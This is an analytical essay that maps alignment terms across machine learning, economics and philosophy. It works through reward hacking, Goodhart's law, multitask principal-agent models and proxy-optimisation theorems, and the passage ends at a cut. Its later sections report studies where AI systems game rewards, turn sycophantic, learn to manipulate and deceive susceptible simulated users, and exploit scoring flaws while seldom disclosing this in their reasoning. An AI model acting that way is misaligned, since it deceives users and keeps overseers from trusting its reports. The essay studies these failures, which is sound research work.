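# Parallel vocabularies for alignment problems in machine learning, economics and philosophy

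## What it means for two fields to study the same problem

The alignment problem is how to get an artificial intelligence (AI) system to pursue what people actually want from it. Most people who work on it under that name are machine learning researchers. Economists have an older literature on getting employees, managers and contractors to pursue what an employer wants, and philosophers write about what happens when people replace a rich aim with a simple number. Each group has its own vocabulary. Some terms from different vocabularies mean the same thing and others only seem to, and comparing their definitions is usually not enough to tell which.

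In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking* (2013), Hong, Hossain and colleagues offered workers in Chinese factories a bonus for the quantity they produced, on top of their base salary. Management normally observed only quantity, so the researchers hired inspectors to check quality without telling the workers. They found that workers traded quality for quantity, but the effect was statistically significant only among those whose base salary was a flat rate, not among those on piece rates, who already earned more by making more.

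OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a system that the company trained to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. A human player understands the goal as finishing quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the course, not for finishing. Broadview Press' *Case Study* (2025) explains that the researchers had assumed a system trained to earn points would end up racing. The system didn't race. According to the AI laboratory DeepMind (2020), the best strategy for points was to go in circles and hit the same blocks over and over.

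In both cases somebody wanted one thing (sound goods, a finished race), rewarded a countable stand-in for it (items, points), and got more of the stand-in and less of what they wanted. But the factory's managers could not see quality without paying for inspectors, while anyone at OpenAI could watch the boat going in circles. A worker also gets tired, wants money for other things, and has a fair idea of what the employer would think of shoddy goods, whereas the system steering the boat had only a score. These differences affect the remedy. OpenAI could in principle rewrite the score to count finishing, but a manager who cannot see quality cannot base a bonus on it.

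### Terms from machine learning and economics

Reinforcement learning trains a system by trial and error. The system acts, a rule called the reward function scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. In CoastRunners, the reward function was the game's points. Nobody can write down a comparable rule for "give a helpful answer", so developers ask people to judge samples of a system's output and then fit a separate model, called a reward model, to those judgements. Training pushes the system towards outputs that the reward model scores highly. Errors can enter because people's judgements of samples may not match what they want, or because the reward model may not match their judgements.

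The true objective is what the designer, employer or society actually cares about, whether or not anyone can write it down. A proxy is a measurable stand-in for it that people use to reward, select or steer. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, the philosopher Neth gives the everyday examples of test scores for education, step counts for health and citation counts for good research. Machine learning researchers call it reward hacking, or specification gaming, when a system scores highly on a proxy reward but does badly on the true objective.

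In economics, a principal is a party who delegates a task and an agent is the party who carries it out. Employers and employees are the obvious example. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) adds shareholders and managers, and citizens and their representatives. The two parties may have different interests, and the agent often knows things the principal does not. The principal may be unable to see what the agent does (moral hazard) or to judge the agent's abilities before hiring (adverse selection). Mechanism design is the branch of economics concerned with designing rules, such as those for an auction or a vote, under which self-interested participants produce the outcome the designer wants.

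Even the word "agent" can mislead, because economists and machine learning researchers use it differently. In machine learning, an agent is any system that acts in an environment, whether or not anyone delegated anything to it. An economist who writes that the agent maximises its payoff is assuming something about what somebody wants, while a machine learning researcher who writes that the agent maximises its reward may only be describing what the training procedure is for.

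### Jingle and jangle fallacies

Psychologists have names for mistakes of this sort. In the jingle fallacy, which Edward Thorndike described in 1904, people take two different things to be the same because they share a name. In the jangle fallacy, which Truman Kelley added in 1927, people take one thing to be two because it has two names. Kelley's example was "intelligence" and "achievement" (Hanfstingl, Oberleiter and colleagues, 2024, *Detecting jingle and jangle fallacies by identifying consistencies and variabilities*).

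*Escaping the Jingle-Jangle Jungle* (Wulff and Mata, 2025) gives a cleaner modern case. The questionnaire item "I finish whatever I begin" can serve as a measure of "grit" or of "conscientiousness", which makes it look as if psychologists have measured two traits. Conversely, two tests of "orderliness" may well measure different traits, since one includes an item about doing unexpected things and the other an item about never being able to find anything. The paper cites a count of more than 38,000 psychological constructs and 43,000 measures in a single database, most of them rarely used. The psychologist Jack Block complained in 1995 that both fallacies waste scientific time, and that some of the redundancy comes from not knowing the history (reprinted in Improbable Research's *Science fallacies in the Jingle Jangle Jungle*, 2020).

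The alignment literature has many possible cases of jangle. Neth lists several on one page: philosophers' value capture, economists' Goodhart's law (a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target), machine learning researchers' reward hacking, and a more general term, proxy failure. Value capture, a term from the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen, concerns the distortion of our own values when we replace them with a metric. In OpenAI's example of reward hacking, the researchers' values didn't change, since they still wanted a finished race. Merging value capture with reward hacking would remove a jangle, but it might create a jingle by giving two different problems the same name.

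*Beyond redundancy* (Hartman, 2026) argues that organisational psychologists worry about jangle (different terms for the same concept) and neglect jingle (the same term for different concepts), largely because standard statistical tools detect overlap more easily than differences in meaning under a shared label. This creates pressure to consolidate terms, even those that mark a real distinction. Looking for parallels between fields creates the same bias, because a mismatch looks like a failed search rather than a finding.

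Software can help find matching concepts but can't settle whether they are the same. Wulff and Mata describe using language models to place thousands of questionnaire items in a semantic space, where texts with similar meanings lie close together. One such exercise produced a scheme for personality measures with 75% fewer constructs. They also warn that concepts with similar meanings are not necessarily the same. A person's feeling of stress and the body's cortisol response are described in similar language but may still be separate things in theory.

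### Equivalence, shared mechanism and analogy

A better test is to ask what carries over from one formulation to the other.

Sometimes two formulations of a problem are formally equivalent, meaning there is a proof that they have the same solutions under stated assumptions. In the 1930s, for example, Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each gave a precise definition of what a mechanical procedure can compute. Church used a notation for functions (the lambda calculus), and Turing used an imaginary machine that reads and writes on a tape. Turing proved that the two definitions pick out exactly the same functions. With such a proof, a theorem about one formulation translates into a theorem about the other, and the different names refer to the same problem. If an assumption changes on one side only, the proof no longer applies.

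The factory and the boat race are more weakly related, since they share a mechanism but differ in their assumptions. Both reward only part of what matters, so behaviour shifts towards that part and the rest suffers. A researcher who understands this in one setting can predict the direction of the effect in the other, but has to check again whether any remedy works. For example, an employer worried about quality can replace the bonus with a flat wage and workers will keep making things, but a reinforcement learning system that gets the same reward whatever it does has nothing to learn from.

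LaCroix's comparison of alignment with the principal–agent problem also belongs at this level. The two problems have a similar structure, but their sources of failure are not quite the same. LaCroix argues that in the economic case, conflicting interests are neither necessary nor sufficient for bad results. A principal who knows everything the agent knows can in theory write a contract that removes the harm, while one who knows less can get bad results even from an agent with identical interests. With an AI system, a badly specified objective can be enough by itself to cause failure.

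Analogy is an even weaker connection. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, in a remark that Neth quotes, compares a system with an incomplete objective to the genie in the lamp and to King Midas. The stories convey the worry well but offer little else. Russell also claims that a system optimising some variables will often push the neglected ones to extreme values. A mathematician can state that claim precisely and look for the conditions under which it holds, which isn't possible with the stories.

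These grades apply to particular formulations, not to whole fields. Narrow models from two fields may be proved equivalent even though the wider problems around them are only analogous. The proof does not justify treating the wider problems as one.

The table lists seven problems and the names used for each. Terms in the same row are suspected matches at any of the three grades, not synonyms.

| Problem | Machine learning | Economics | Philosophy |
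|---|---|---|---|
| Imperfect measures | reward hacking, specification gaming | multitask incentive distortion, Goodhart's law | value capture |
| Selection of the highest estimate | overestimation bias, maximisation bias | winner's curse, optimizer's curse | optimizer's curse (a borrowed name) |
| Responses to a rule | performative prediction, strategic classification | Lucas critique | looping effects, reflexive prediction |
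| Inferred preferences | inverse reinforcement learning, reward modelling | revealed preference, dynamic discrete choice | radical interpretation |
| Combined preferences | pluralistic alignment | social choice, preference aggregation | judgement aggregation, interpersonal comparison |
| Signal tampering | wireheading, reward tampering | manipulation of performance measures | the experience machine |
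| Incomplete instructions | reward misspecification | incomplete contracts | open texture |

The rows also differ in whether the two groups had contact. Researchers on pluralistic alignment draw openly on social choice theory, as LaCroix notes, so any agreement between those two fields is partly borrowed. Agreement is more surprising between groups that worked without contact, and they may have wasted effort duplicating each other's work.

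### Duplicated and missed results

The sociologist Merton (1961), in *Singletons and multiples in scientific discovery*, called independent discoveries of the same thing "multiples" and argued that they are the normal pattern in science, so discoveries made by only one person are the ones that need a special explanation. The boldest version of this view, quoted in the University of Turku's *Classics in Historiography of Science*, is that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiples. The idea is itself a multiple. Merton (1963), in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, traced its ingredients to Francis Bacon and named Macaulay, Comte, Engels and Einstein among the many who had since come upon it, mostly without developing it further.

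Merton's evidence was 264 cases. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, examined 12,564 highly cited papers that later authors tend to cite without also citing the papers' own sources, a sign that the new work has displaced the old. They counted papers that displaced the same source as multiple discoveries. Some groups of co-discoverers were far larger than Merton's statistical model allows, which was a Poisson distribution, used to describe rare independent events. Li and colleagues conclude that Merton's core claim is right, although his model is wrong.

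Breakthroughs cluster, but this is weak evidence about separated fields. Two papers can displace the same source and still answer different questions. More importantly, the method can only group papers that share their most-cited reference, so it would never match an economist's paper with a computer scientist's if their bibliographies were separate. The main dataset also excludes conference papers, which include much of the best-known work in machine learning. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) suggests comparing individual theorems, which is slow but lets one check whether the results really coincide.

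When two fields study the same problem, one possible loss is a duplicated result, where someone publishes as new what an earlier result in the other field already contained. Establishing this requires dates, which can mislead, since the factory experiment circulated as a working paper in 2013 and reached a journal only in 2018. It also requires deriving the later result from the earlier one under the later paper's assumptions, because a resemblance between the abstracts is not enough. Finally, it requires checking what the later paper cited and what it claimed as its own, because a paper that credits its predecessor and extends it is not a duplicate.

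The other loss is a missed result, one that was available in one field and would have changed later work in another, but that nobody there used. This is harder to show because it involves a counterfactual. A critic has to point to something specific in the later work, such as an error that the earlier result rules out or a remedy that the researchers never tried, and explain why the earlier result carries over. The result must also have been available at the time. Much of what Henry Cavendish discovered stayed unknown after his death, so the people who rediscovered it had not missed anything they could have looked up.

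Citations help with both questions, but a missing citation does not prove ignorance. Authors may know a result and judge it irrelevant, cite a textbook instead of the original, or consider the point too familiar to need a reference. A citation also proves little, since people cite papers they haven't used. An author's own account of what they had read is better evidence where it exists. Summary statistics are worse evidence. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) shows that a single missing citation can move the index behind Li and colleagues' test from one end of its scale to the other, and that the index can miss a simultaneous discovery if one of the papers cites the other.

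Duplicated research can be useful. Merton pointed out that published findings often go unnoticed, so a repeat discovery may be what finally gets one into use. Funders who allow only one team per problem also run a risk, because nobody knows how many attempts a hard problem needs. Independent rediscovery can also confirm that a finding is true, although Merton added that people have sometimes independently made the same error.

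Rediscovery confirms some results more than others. A second proof adds little to a correct one, but a model of behaviour can gain more support. If one group starts from factories and another from video games, and both find that rewarding part of a task damages the rest, the effect probably does not depend on the details of either setting. That inference is weaker if both groups took their central assumption, that the agent maximises something, from the same textbooks.

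## Rewarding what can be measured

The factory bonus and the boat race went wrong in a similar way. Since the 1970s, people in several fields have given this kind of failure names that imply different things about what fails and who causes it. Economists modeled the problem mathematically in 1991, and machine learning researchers built another model in 2020. The two models overlap more than a reader would expect from their bibliographies.

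### The names and their claims

In the early 1970s central banks began to guide policy by monetary targets. A bank would pick the measure of the money supply that had tracked national income most closely, then try to control inflation by controlling that measure. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, most severely for the measures the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, the British economist Charles Goodhart attributed this to "Goodhart's Law", that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone uses it for control. In an account reposted in 2018 as *Goodhart's law*, Goodhart calls this a humorous, throwaway line based on only limited observation. In an interview quoted in Radix UK's *Big data*, Goodhart reports being better known for it than for perhaps hundreds of more serious articles.

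The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the most quoted version of Goodhart's law in 1997: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her wording shifts the subject from correlations in general to measures that people have to meet. It also leaves out a point Goodhart thought important, that authorities who set a target may tolerate manipulation they notice because they want to be able to claim success.

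The American psychologist Donald Campbell came to a related conclusion from evaluating social programmes. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change*, Campbell (1976) argued that the more people rely on a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it was meant to monitor. He had presented a version of the paper in Hungary in May 1974, so the two laws are about the same age. Campbell's is stronger in one respect, because it covers damage to the process as well as to the measure. If teachers drop everything outside the test, pupils lose part of their education, in addition to inspectors losing a reliable measure of it.

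In "On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B" (1975), the management scholar Steven Kerr included the example of a university that hopes for good teaching but rewards publication. Nobody had much reason to think that publications tracked teaching, so the reward was wrong from the start and there was no statistical regularity to collapse.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made "reward hacking" a standard term in machine learning. The paper credits economists with Goodhart's law and uses "reward hacking" more narrowly than people do now. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2020) summarises the original sense as exploiting loopholes in a reward function. Amodei and colleagues used a separate term, "negative side effects", for cases where designers leave out a feature that turns out to matter.

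Economists had seen both problems, neglect and faking. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, discuss a proposal to pay American teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and written expression to drill the basic skills tested. The article also mentions a case of faking, in which a teacher in Greenville, South Carolina, passed pupils the answers to a statewide test. The two problems need different remedies, because a test that covered more subjects would reduce the neglect without stopping anyone from leaking the answers.

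Value capture, which Nguyen described in a 2024 paper of that name, differs from all of these because it changes what a person wants. Someone with rich and subtle values enters a setting that presents a simplified version of them, usually a number, and begins to reason in terms of the number instead. Someone who buys a step counter for their health may end up caring about steps. A factory worker who skimps on quality for a bonus still has the same preferences, and would presumably go back to making sound goods if the bonus ended. After value capture, removing the reward may change nothing, because the person now wants the number. There may also be no principal to redesign the contract.

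Neth argues that value capture is often bad because maximising a proxy eventually leads to bad outcomes. This is probably part of the explanation, but it depends on a fixed standard of what is good, and the captured person's own standard has changed. Nguyen also objects to people letting an institution decide what matters to them. That objection would hold even if the institution's metric happened to produce good results.

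### The multitask model

Holmstrom and Milgrom wanted to explain why employers use performance pay much less than economic theory at the time implied they should. Contracts for home remodelling, for example, rarely include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common and can be very disruptive. Commercial construction contracts often do include one. They argue that this is because commercial buyers can specify and monitor the quality of the work, whereas a homeowner has no good measure of courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice, so a bonus for speed would come at the expense of these.

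Suppose, for example, that an employee spends e₁ hours a day on one task and e₂ hours on another, and the output is worth √(e₁ × e₂), so it is worth nothing if either task is completely neglected. The employer can observe only e₁. The employee has no preference between the tasks, is happiest working 10 hours a day in total, and bears a personal cost of ½(T − 10)² for working T hours.

On a flat wage, the employee works 10 hours and is willing to split them however the employer asks. The best split is five and five, which produces √25 = 5.

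If the employer adds a bonus of 2 for each hour of e₁, the employee moves all their hours from the unobserved task to the observed one, because each hour moved earns 2 and takes no extra effort. The employee then adds hours until the cost of another hour, T − 10, equals the bonus, at 12 hours. Output is then √(12 × 0) = 0. The bonus only transfers money from the employer to the employee, but with no output and a cost to the employee of 2 for the two extra hours, their combined position falls from 5 to −2.

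A smaller bonus does no better. At a hundredth of a unit per hour, the employee works 10.01 hours, all on the observed task, and still produces nothing. A penalty on the observed task pushes all the hours onto the other task, with the same result. The best incentive is zero, and Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for any output function that rises with both kinds of effort but is worth nothing without the unmeasured kind. Their result holds even if the employee is indifferent to risk, whereas the standard explanation for weak incentives was that bonuses depend partly on luck and employers have to compensate cautious employees for bearing that risk.

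The jump from 5 to 0 depends on the hours being perfectly interchangeable. Suppose instead that the employee would ideally do five hours of each task and bears a cost of ½(e₁ − 5)² + ½(e₂ − 5)² + k(e₁ − 5)(e₂ − 5), where k runs from 0 (the tasks don't compete) to 1 (which gives back the original cost). Each extra hour of observed work now cuts the unobserved work by k hours, so the best bonus equals the value to the employer of one observed hour minus the value of k unobserved hours. This is Holmstrom and Milgrom's general formula without the risk terms.

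| How strongly the tasks compete (k) | Best bonus per observed hour | Observed hours | Unobserved hours | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 5.48 | 5.00 | 5.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.22 | 5.29 | 4.85 | 5.07 |
| 1 | 0 | 5.00 | 5.00 | 5.00 |

In general, incentives should be weak when measured work displaces unmeasured work, with zero as the extreme case. The formula can also give a negative bonus, meaning the employer should penalise a useful activity because it crowds out a more useful one. If the tasks help each other, the best bonus is higher than it would be for the measured task alone.

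The model also suggests remedies that don't involve pay. Employers can restrict what else employees do, and should restrict it most where performance is hardest to measure. On this account, it makes sense to let a salesperson on commission run more personal errands during working hours than a bureaucrat on a fixed wage. Employers can also redraw jobs so that one worker does the easily measured tasks under strong incentives and another does the rest under weak ones, even if the two workers are identical.

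*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) reached a similar conclusion with a different model, in which the agent learns something about the circumstances that the principal can't see. On some days, effort raises the performance measure a lot and real value only a little. In a simplified version, an hour of effort adds p to the measure and v to real value, both of which vary from day to day, and e hours cost the agent ½e². An agent who is paid b per unit of the measure works b × p hours. If E denotes the average over days, the average combined gain is b × E[pv] − ½b² × E[p²], which is largest at b = E[pv] / E[p²]. The share of the best possible gain achieved at this b is E[pv]² / (E[p²] × E[v²]), which is the squared correlation between p and v, measured around zero.

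The correlation is between effort's effect on the measure and its effect on value, whereas the central banks relied on the correlation between the measure and value themselves. Hospitals' survival rates may track their quality of care very well across the country, yet a hospital under pressure can raise its rate by turning away the sickest patients. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that their model can reproduce Baker's by treating effort in each set of circumstances as a separate task.

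### What happens to features missing from the proxy

In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, the state of the world is a list of features that a person cares about, such as happiness and beauty. More of each feature is better, but increasing any of them always uses more of a limited supply of resources. Each feature has a minimum value. The person gives an AI system a proxy that depends on only some of the features, and the system keeps changing the world to raise the proxy's value. The model does not include wages, effort or tastes.

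Their basic theorem is that if this process settles down, every feature missing from the proxy ends up at its minimum. Suppose the process has settled and some missing feature is still above its minimum. The system could lower that feature slightly, which would free some resources and leave the proxy unchanged. It could then raise the proxy by spending those resources on a feature the proxy includes, so the proxy wasn't at its maximum.

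In their example, a company ranks online content and cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Its utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each is 5. If the company optimises only revenue and engagement quality, those two rise to about 7.1 each and the other two fall to their minimum. If that minimum is zero, utility drops to about 14.1.

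This theorem alone doesn't show that optimising a proxy is harmful, since the missing features might not matter much. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore add a condition called compactness. Ignoring the minimum values, it requires that for any level of utility, moving far enough in any direction always leads to a state that either exceeds the available resources or falls below that level. They prove that compactness holds if and only if optimising any incomplete proxy eventually pushes utility below any given level, provided that some missing feature can fall far enough.

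Neth thinks this is the wrong condition, and gives an example with two features. True utility is x + y, the proxy is x alone, neither feature can go below zero, and resources limit the world to states where 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20. The best state has both features at about 3.32, for a utility of about 6.64. The proxy is highest when y is zero and x is about 4.25, so utility ends up at about 4.25 wherever the process starts. The system could take different paths to that state, but suppose it first uses spare resources to raise x and only then lowers y.

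| Starting point | Utility at the start | Utility when spare resources run out | Utility at the proxy's maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6 | 6.58 | 4.25 |
| (2, 2) | 4 | 6 | 4.25 |

Maximising the proxy from (3, 3) leaves the person worse off than doing nothing, while maximising it from (2, 2) leaves them slightly better off. Compactness holds in both cases, so it can't distinguish harmful proxies from harmless ones. The theorem guarantees harm only if y can fall far enough, and compactness doesn't ensure this. Here y can't fall below zero.

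The compactness condition is also too strong, because it rules out any utility function with a floor. For a utility level below the floor, the collection of feasible states with at least that much utility includes every feasible state. The features in those states can fall without limit, so the collection isn't compact. Yet the problem can still occur when utility has a floor. Neth shows this by squeezing x + y into the range from 0 to 1 with a function that keeps the ranking of states the same. The best state and the state that maximizes the proxy don't change, but compactness now fails.

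Neth offers two replacements, Minimal Balance and Actual Balance. Minimal Balance requires that in any state with the highest true utility, at least one missing feature is above its minimum. Together with the basic theorem, this implies that the proxy's maximum is never the true maximum. Both starting points satisfy Minimal Balance, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but Actual Balance does. It requires that some missing feature is above its minimum now, and that every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than the present one. This holds from (3, 3), where the present state is worth 6 and the best state with y at zero is worth 4.25, but not from (2, 2).

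Actual Balance is a better condition, partly because it requires only a ranking of states and not a numerical scale of value. But it's also very close to the conclusion. The theorem shows that the missing feature will hit its minimum, and Actual Balance is the assumption that any such state is worse than today's. The argument therefore works in a given case only if that assumption is true. Neth defends it on the grounds that the present world is at least somewhat well-rounded. The result also covers only where the process ends up, not how long it takes.

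The model can also be used to estimate the value of better measurement. Neth defines ideal proxy loss as the difference in true utility between the best possible state and the one the proxy leads to, which is about 2.4 in the example. A person should be willing to sacrifice up to that much utility to learn and pursue their true utility function.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider remedies. If the system can hold constant every feature missing from the proxy, each gain in the proxy is a real gain. If the person can also replace the proxy frequently, and each proxy covers the features that currently give the most and the least value per unit of resources, the process reaches the best possible state. Neth objects that this requires someone to measure the features, and the proxy was used because they could not be measured.

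### What the 1991 model already contained

In both models, rewarding only part of what matters can drive the rest to its minimum and leave the principal worse off than with no reward at all. The models partly coincide. Once the employee in the worked example has decided on a total number of hours, he only has to get as many observed hours as possible out of that total. This problem satisfies the assumptions of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem, so that step in the 1991 proof is a special case of the theorem. Holmstrom and Milgrom's assumption that output is worthless without the unmeasured task also implies Actual Balance when the flat wage is the starting point, because the employee then starts at an output of 5 and every state with e₂ at zero is worth 0.

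The later model is more general in other ways. It covers any number of features, any proxy that rises with the features it includes, and any process that eventually maximises the proxy, whether or not something with preferences drives it. It also gives an exact condition for unlimited harm and allows the proxy to change over time.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model omits the principal's choice of how strong to make the incentive, which is the subject of Holmstrom and Milgrom's main results. It also excludes cases where a neglected feature supports a rewarded one, because it assumes that lowering any feature always frees resources for the others. For example, a courier paid per parcel has a reason to maintain the van even if nobody pays for maintenance, because a broken van delivers nothing. Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula includes such cases and predicts that the unmeasured work will increase.

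Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe their model of a principal–agent problem as novel. They cite Kerr and several economists on incomplete contracts, but neither Holmstrom and Milgrom nor Baker. Ignorance of economics probably doesn't explain the omission, because Hadfield-Menell had published a paper on incomplete contracting and AI the year before with Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar. Neth cites Goodhart, Kerr and Nguyen but also omits the multitask literature.

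### Weak incentives and limits on training

The economists' main remedy, a flat reward, could work for language models. Developers train these models on large amounts of text before using any reward, and the trained models already write sensible answers. With a flat reward they would keep doing so, much as a salaried employee keeps working. A reinforcement learning system that starts from nothing, however, learns nothing from a flat reward.

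Developers often also penalise drift away from this starting model. Training then maximises a × (proxy score) − (distance from the starting model), where a weaker penalty means a larger a. The employee in the multitask model maximises (bonus) × (measured effort) − (cost of departing from the preferred working day). The two expressions have the same form, where a corresponds to the bonus and the starting model corresponds to what the employee does unprompted. So a penalty on drift is a fairly close counterpart of a weak incentive.

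With the usual distance measure, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a small increase in *a* makes each output more likely in proportion to how far its proxy score is above average. The average true value therefore changes at a rate equal to the covariance between proxy score and true value among the model's current outputs. If the two are positively correlated in the starting model's outputs, a little optimisation helps, and further optimisation stops helping when the covariance reaches zero. This is more like the middle row of the bonus table than the bottom row, where any positive incentive was ruinous.

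The correspondence has limits. The employee's cost is real, and a good contract has to take it into account, whereas the designer chooses the penalty on drift and can set it at any level. The distance also doesn't distinguish harmful drift from harmless drift, so a small change in the outputs could still ruin something important. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose holding the missing features themselves constant, which would be much safer but also much harder to do.

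Early stopping is a looser match. The employee jumps straight to the new optimum when the bonus changes, leaving no halfway point to stop at. Training moves gradually, and in Neth's example, someone who stopped the process when the spare resources ran out would get a utility of 6 or 6.58 instead of 4.25. Neth uses the name chill optimization for the strategy of running the process until true utility starts to fall, then stopping to look for a better proxy. This requires knowing whether true utility is rising or falling, which an employer who pays a flat wage doesn't need to know. The direction can be hard to tell because effects may be delayed or have other causes.

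In practice the two techniques may do much the same thing. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2023), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgement and trained language models to score well on smaller models that imitated it. The smaller models' scores kept rising while the large model's scores rose and then fell, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell predict. A KL penalty did not improve the best trade-off between the large model's score and drift, and its effect was similar to stopping early.

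A third option is to limit what the system can do. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) studies systems that pursue a fixed objective defined over outcomes. It calls a result catastrophic if it is clearly worse than what a system acting with no knowledge of the world would achieve. Under the paper's conditions, a highly competent system is dangerous in a way that one behaving randomly is not, but limiting capability by the right amount avoids catastrophe and still produces something valuable. This differs from weakening the incentive. Capping the employee's day at five hours would not help in the worked example, because the employee would spend all five on the observed task.

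### Multitask theory applied to AI

In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) apply the economists' model directly to AI. They credit Baker as well as Holmstrom and Milgrom, but don't cite Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell. In their model, an AI system divides a fixed budget of effort among several dimensions of quality, and the evaluation covers only some of them. The system's behaviour reflects a mixture of the designer's true weights and the evaluation's weights, and a parameter λ sets how much of the mixture comes from the evaluation.

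Their main proposition is that dimensions outside the evaluation get less effort than the designer would choose. The proof works, and they acknowledge that the proposition is an instance of the 1991 result. They present a "distortion index" for each dimension as the practical advance. The index is the weight the system gives the dimension divided by its true weight. An index above 1 is supposed to mean that the system puts too much effort into that dimension, which would let developers predict reward hacking before release.

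This is wrong because effort is limited, and effort spent on one dimension is unavailable for the others. Suppose there are three equally important dimensions, quality on each is the square root of the effort spent on it, and λ is ½. The evaluation gives the three dimensions weights of 1.2, 10 and 0. The effort spent on each dimension is then proportional to the square of the weight the system gives it.

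| Dimension | True weight | Evaluation's weight | System's weight | Index | System's share of effort | Best share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 4% | 33% |
| Second | 1 | 10 | 5.5 | 5.5 | 95% | 33% |
| Third | 1 | none | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1% | 33% |

The first dimension has an index above 1 and gets about an eighth of the effort it should. The correct threshold depends on all the other dimensions. Wang and Huang also claim that a higher index means more effort, but this is guaranteed only if the true weights are equal.

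Their most striking claim is that reward hacking gets worse without bound as systems acquire more tools. Tools interact in pairs, so the dimensions of quality grow roughly with the square of the number of tools, and evaluation covers a shrinking share of them. The falling coverage is plausible, but the claim also assumes that less coverage always means more distortion, which is false in their model. Suppose that every true weight is 1, λ is still ½, and the evaluation covers a single dimension with a weight of 1. With two tools and three dimensions, the designer loses about 5.7% of the achievable value. With 14 tools and 105 dimensions, the loss is about 0.5%. The loss shrinks because the system in this model already gives the unevaluated dimensions the right weights relative to each other, so one evaluated dimension causes less distortion overall as their number grows. Real systems may well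 get worse as they gain tools, but showing that would need a different argument.

Even a corrected index would be hard to use because it requires the true weights, which designers don't have. Wang and Huang suggest estimating them from experts or user studies, but they ran no experiments. They also don't let the designer choose how strongly to optimise, so they don't reach the economists' most distinctive conclusion, that the best incentive may be weak or zero.

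### Reward hacking in language models

Some evidence from language models resembles the neglect in the multitask model. Wang and Huang point to overlong answers, where evaluation scores tend to rise with length, and to sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. They attribute sycophancy to the trouble human raters have telling a correct but uncomfortable answer from a wrong but pleasing one. Training on those ratings then favours approval over accuracy.

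Neth cites two studies that go further. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2025), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users and found that the models learned to manipulate the users. When only 2% of the users were susceptible, the models learned to identify them and behaved normally with the others. In *Feedback Loops With Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), Alexander Pan and colleagues found that the problem can arise without further training. A model that repeatedly revised posts to get more engagement also made them more toxic.

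Other evidence is closer to the case of the teacher who leaked the answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic trained a model in six settings, each with a deliberate flaw in the scoring. The model learned to exploit the flaw in more than 99% of cases. Neither the 1991 model's main results nor the 2020 theorem specifically predicts this, since both are about diverting resources from one real good to another.

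The theorem predicts that neglected qualities will fall to their minimum in the long run, but none of these experiments shows that happening. Marklund and colleagues note that most published examples of reward hacking are benign, and that developers can typically fix the problem by changing the objective. But developers have to notice the problem first, and in five of Chen and colleagues' six settings, the model mentioned the flaw in its written reasoning less than 2% of the time.

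## Choosing the option with the highest estimate

A proxy can mislead even when it covers everything that matters and is right on average. Suppose a manager chooses whichever of ten projects has the highest estimated value. The projects' true values come from a standard normal distribution (a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1), and an analyst estimates each with an independent error from the same distribution. The errors average zero, so no estimate is biased. The chosen project's estimate averages about 2.18, but its true value averages only about 1.09.

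An estimate can be high because the project is good or because the error is favourable, and picking the highest estimate selects for both. The estimates have a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The highest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution averages 1.54, so the highest estimate averages 1.54 × √2, or 2.18. Values and errors contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any estimate is error, and the manager should halve it. In general, the fraction to keep is the variance of the true values divided by the variance of the estimates. Unbiased estimates are right on average for projects with a given true value, but the manager needs to know the average true value of projects with a given estimate.

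| Number of options | Winner's estimate | Winner's true value | True value of the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

Adding more options makes the one with the highest estimate more overrated, but also better. The manager should therefore still choose it, but expect less than the estimate. This changes if some estimates are less precise than others. Arbital's *Goodhart's Curse*, a page on AI alignment, gives an example with five actions worth $10 each, estimated to within about $2, and five worth −$20 each, estimated to within about $100. One of the bad actions will have the highest estimate about nine times in ten. Halving every estimate would not help, because their order would stay the same, but shrinking the imprecise estimates much more than the precise ones would help.

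### From oil leases to Goodhart's law

Animal breeders have long used the same correction. The offspring of selected animals exceed the herd's average by only a fraction of their parents' advantage. The breeder's equation gives this fraction, which is a half in the manager's case. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, cite a 1937 source for the equation.

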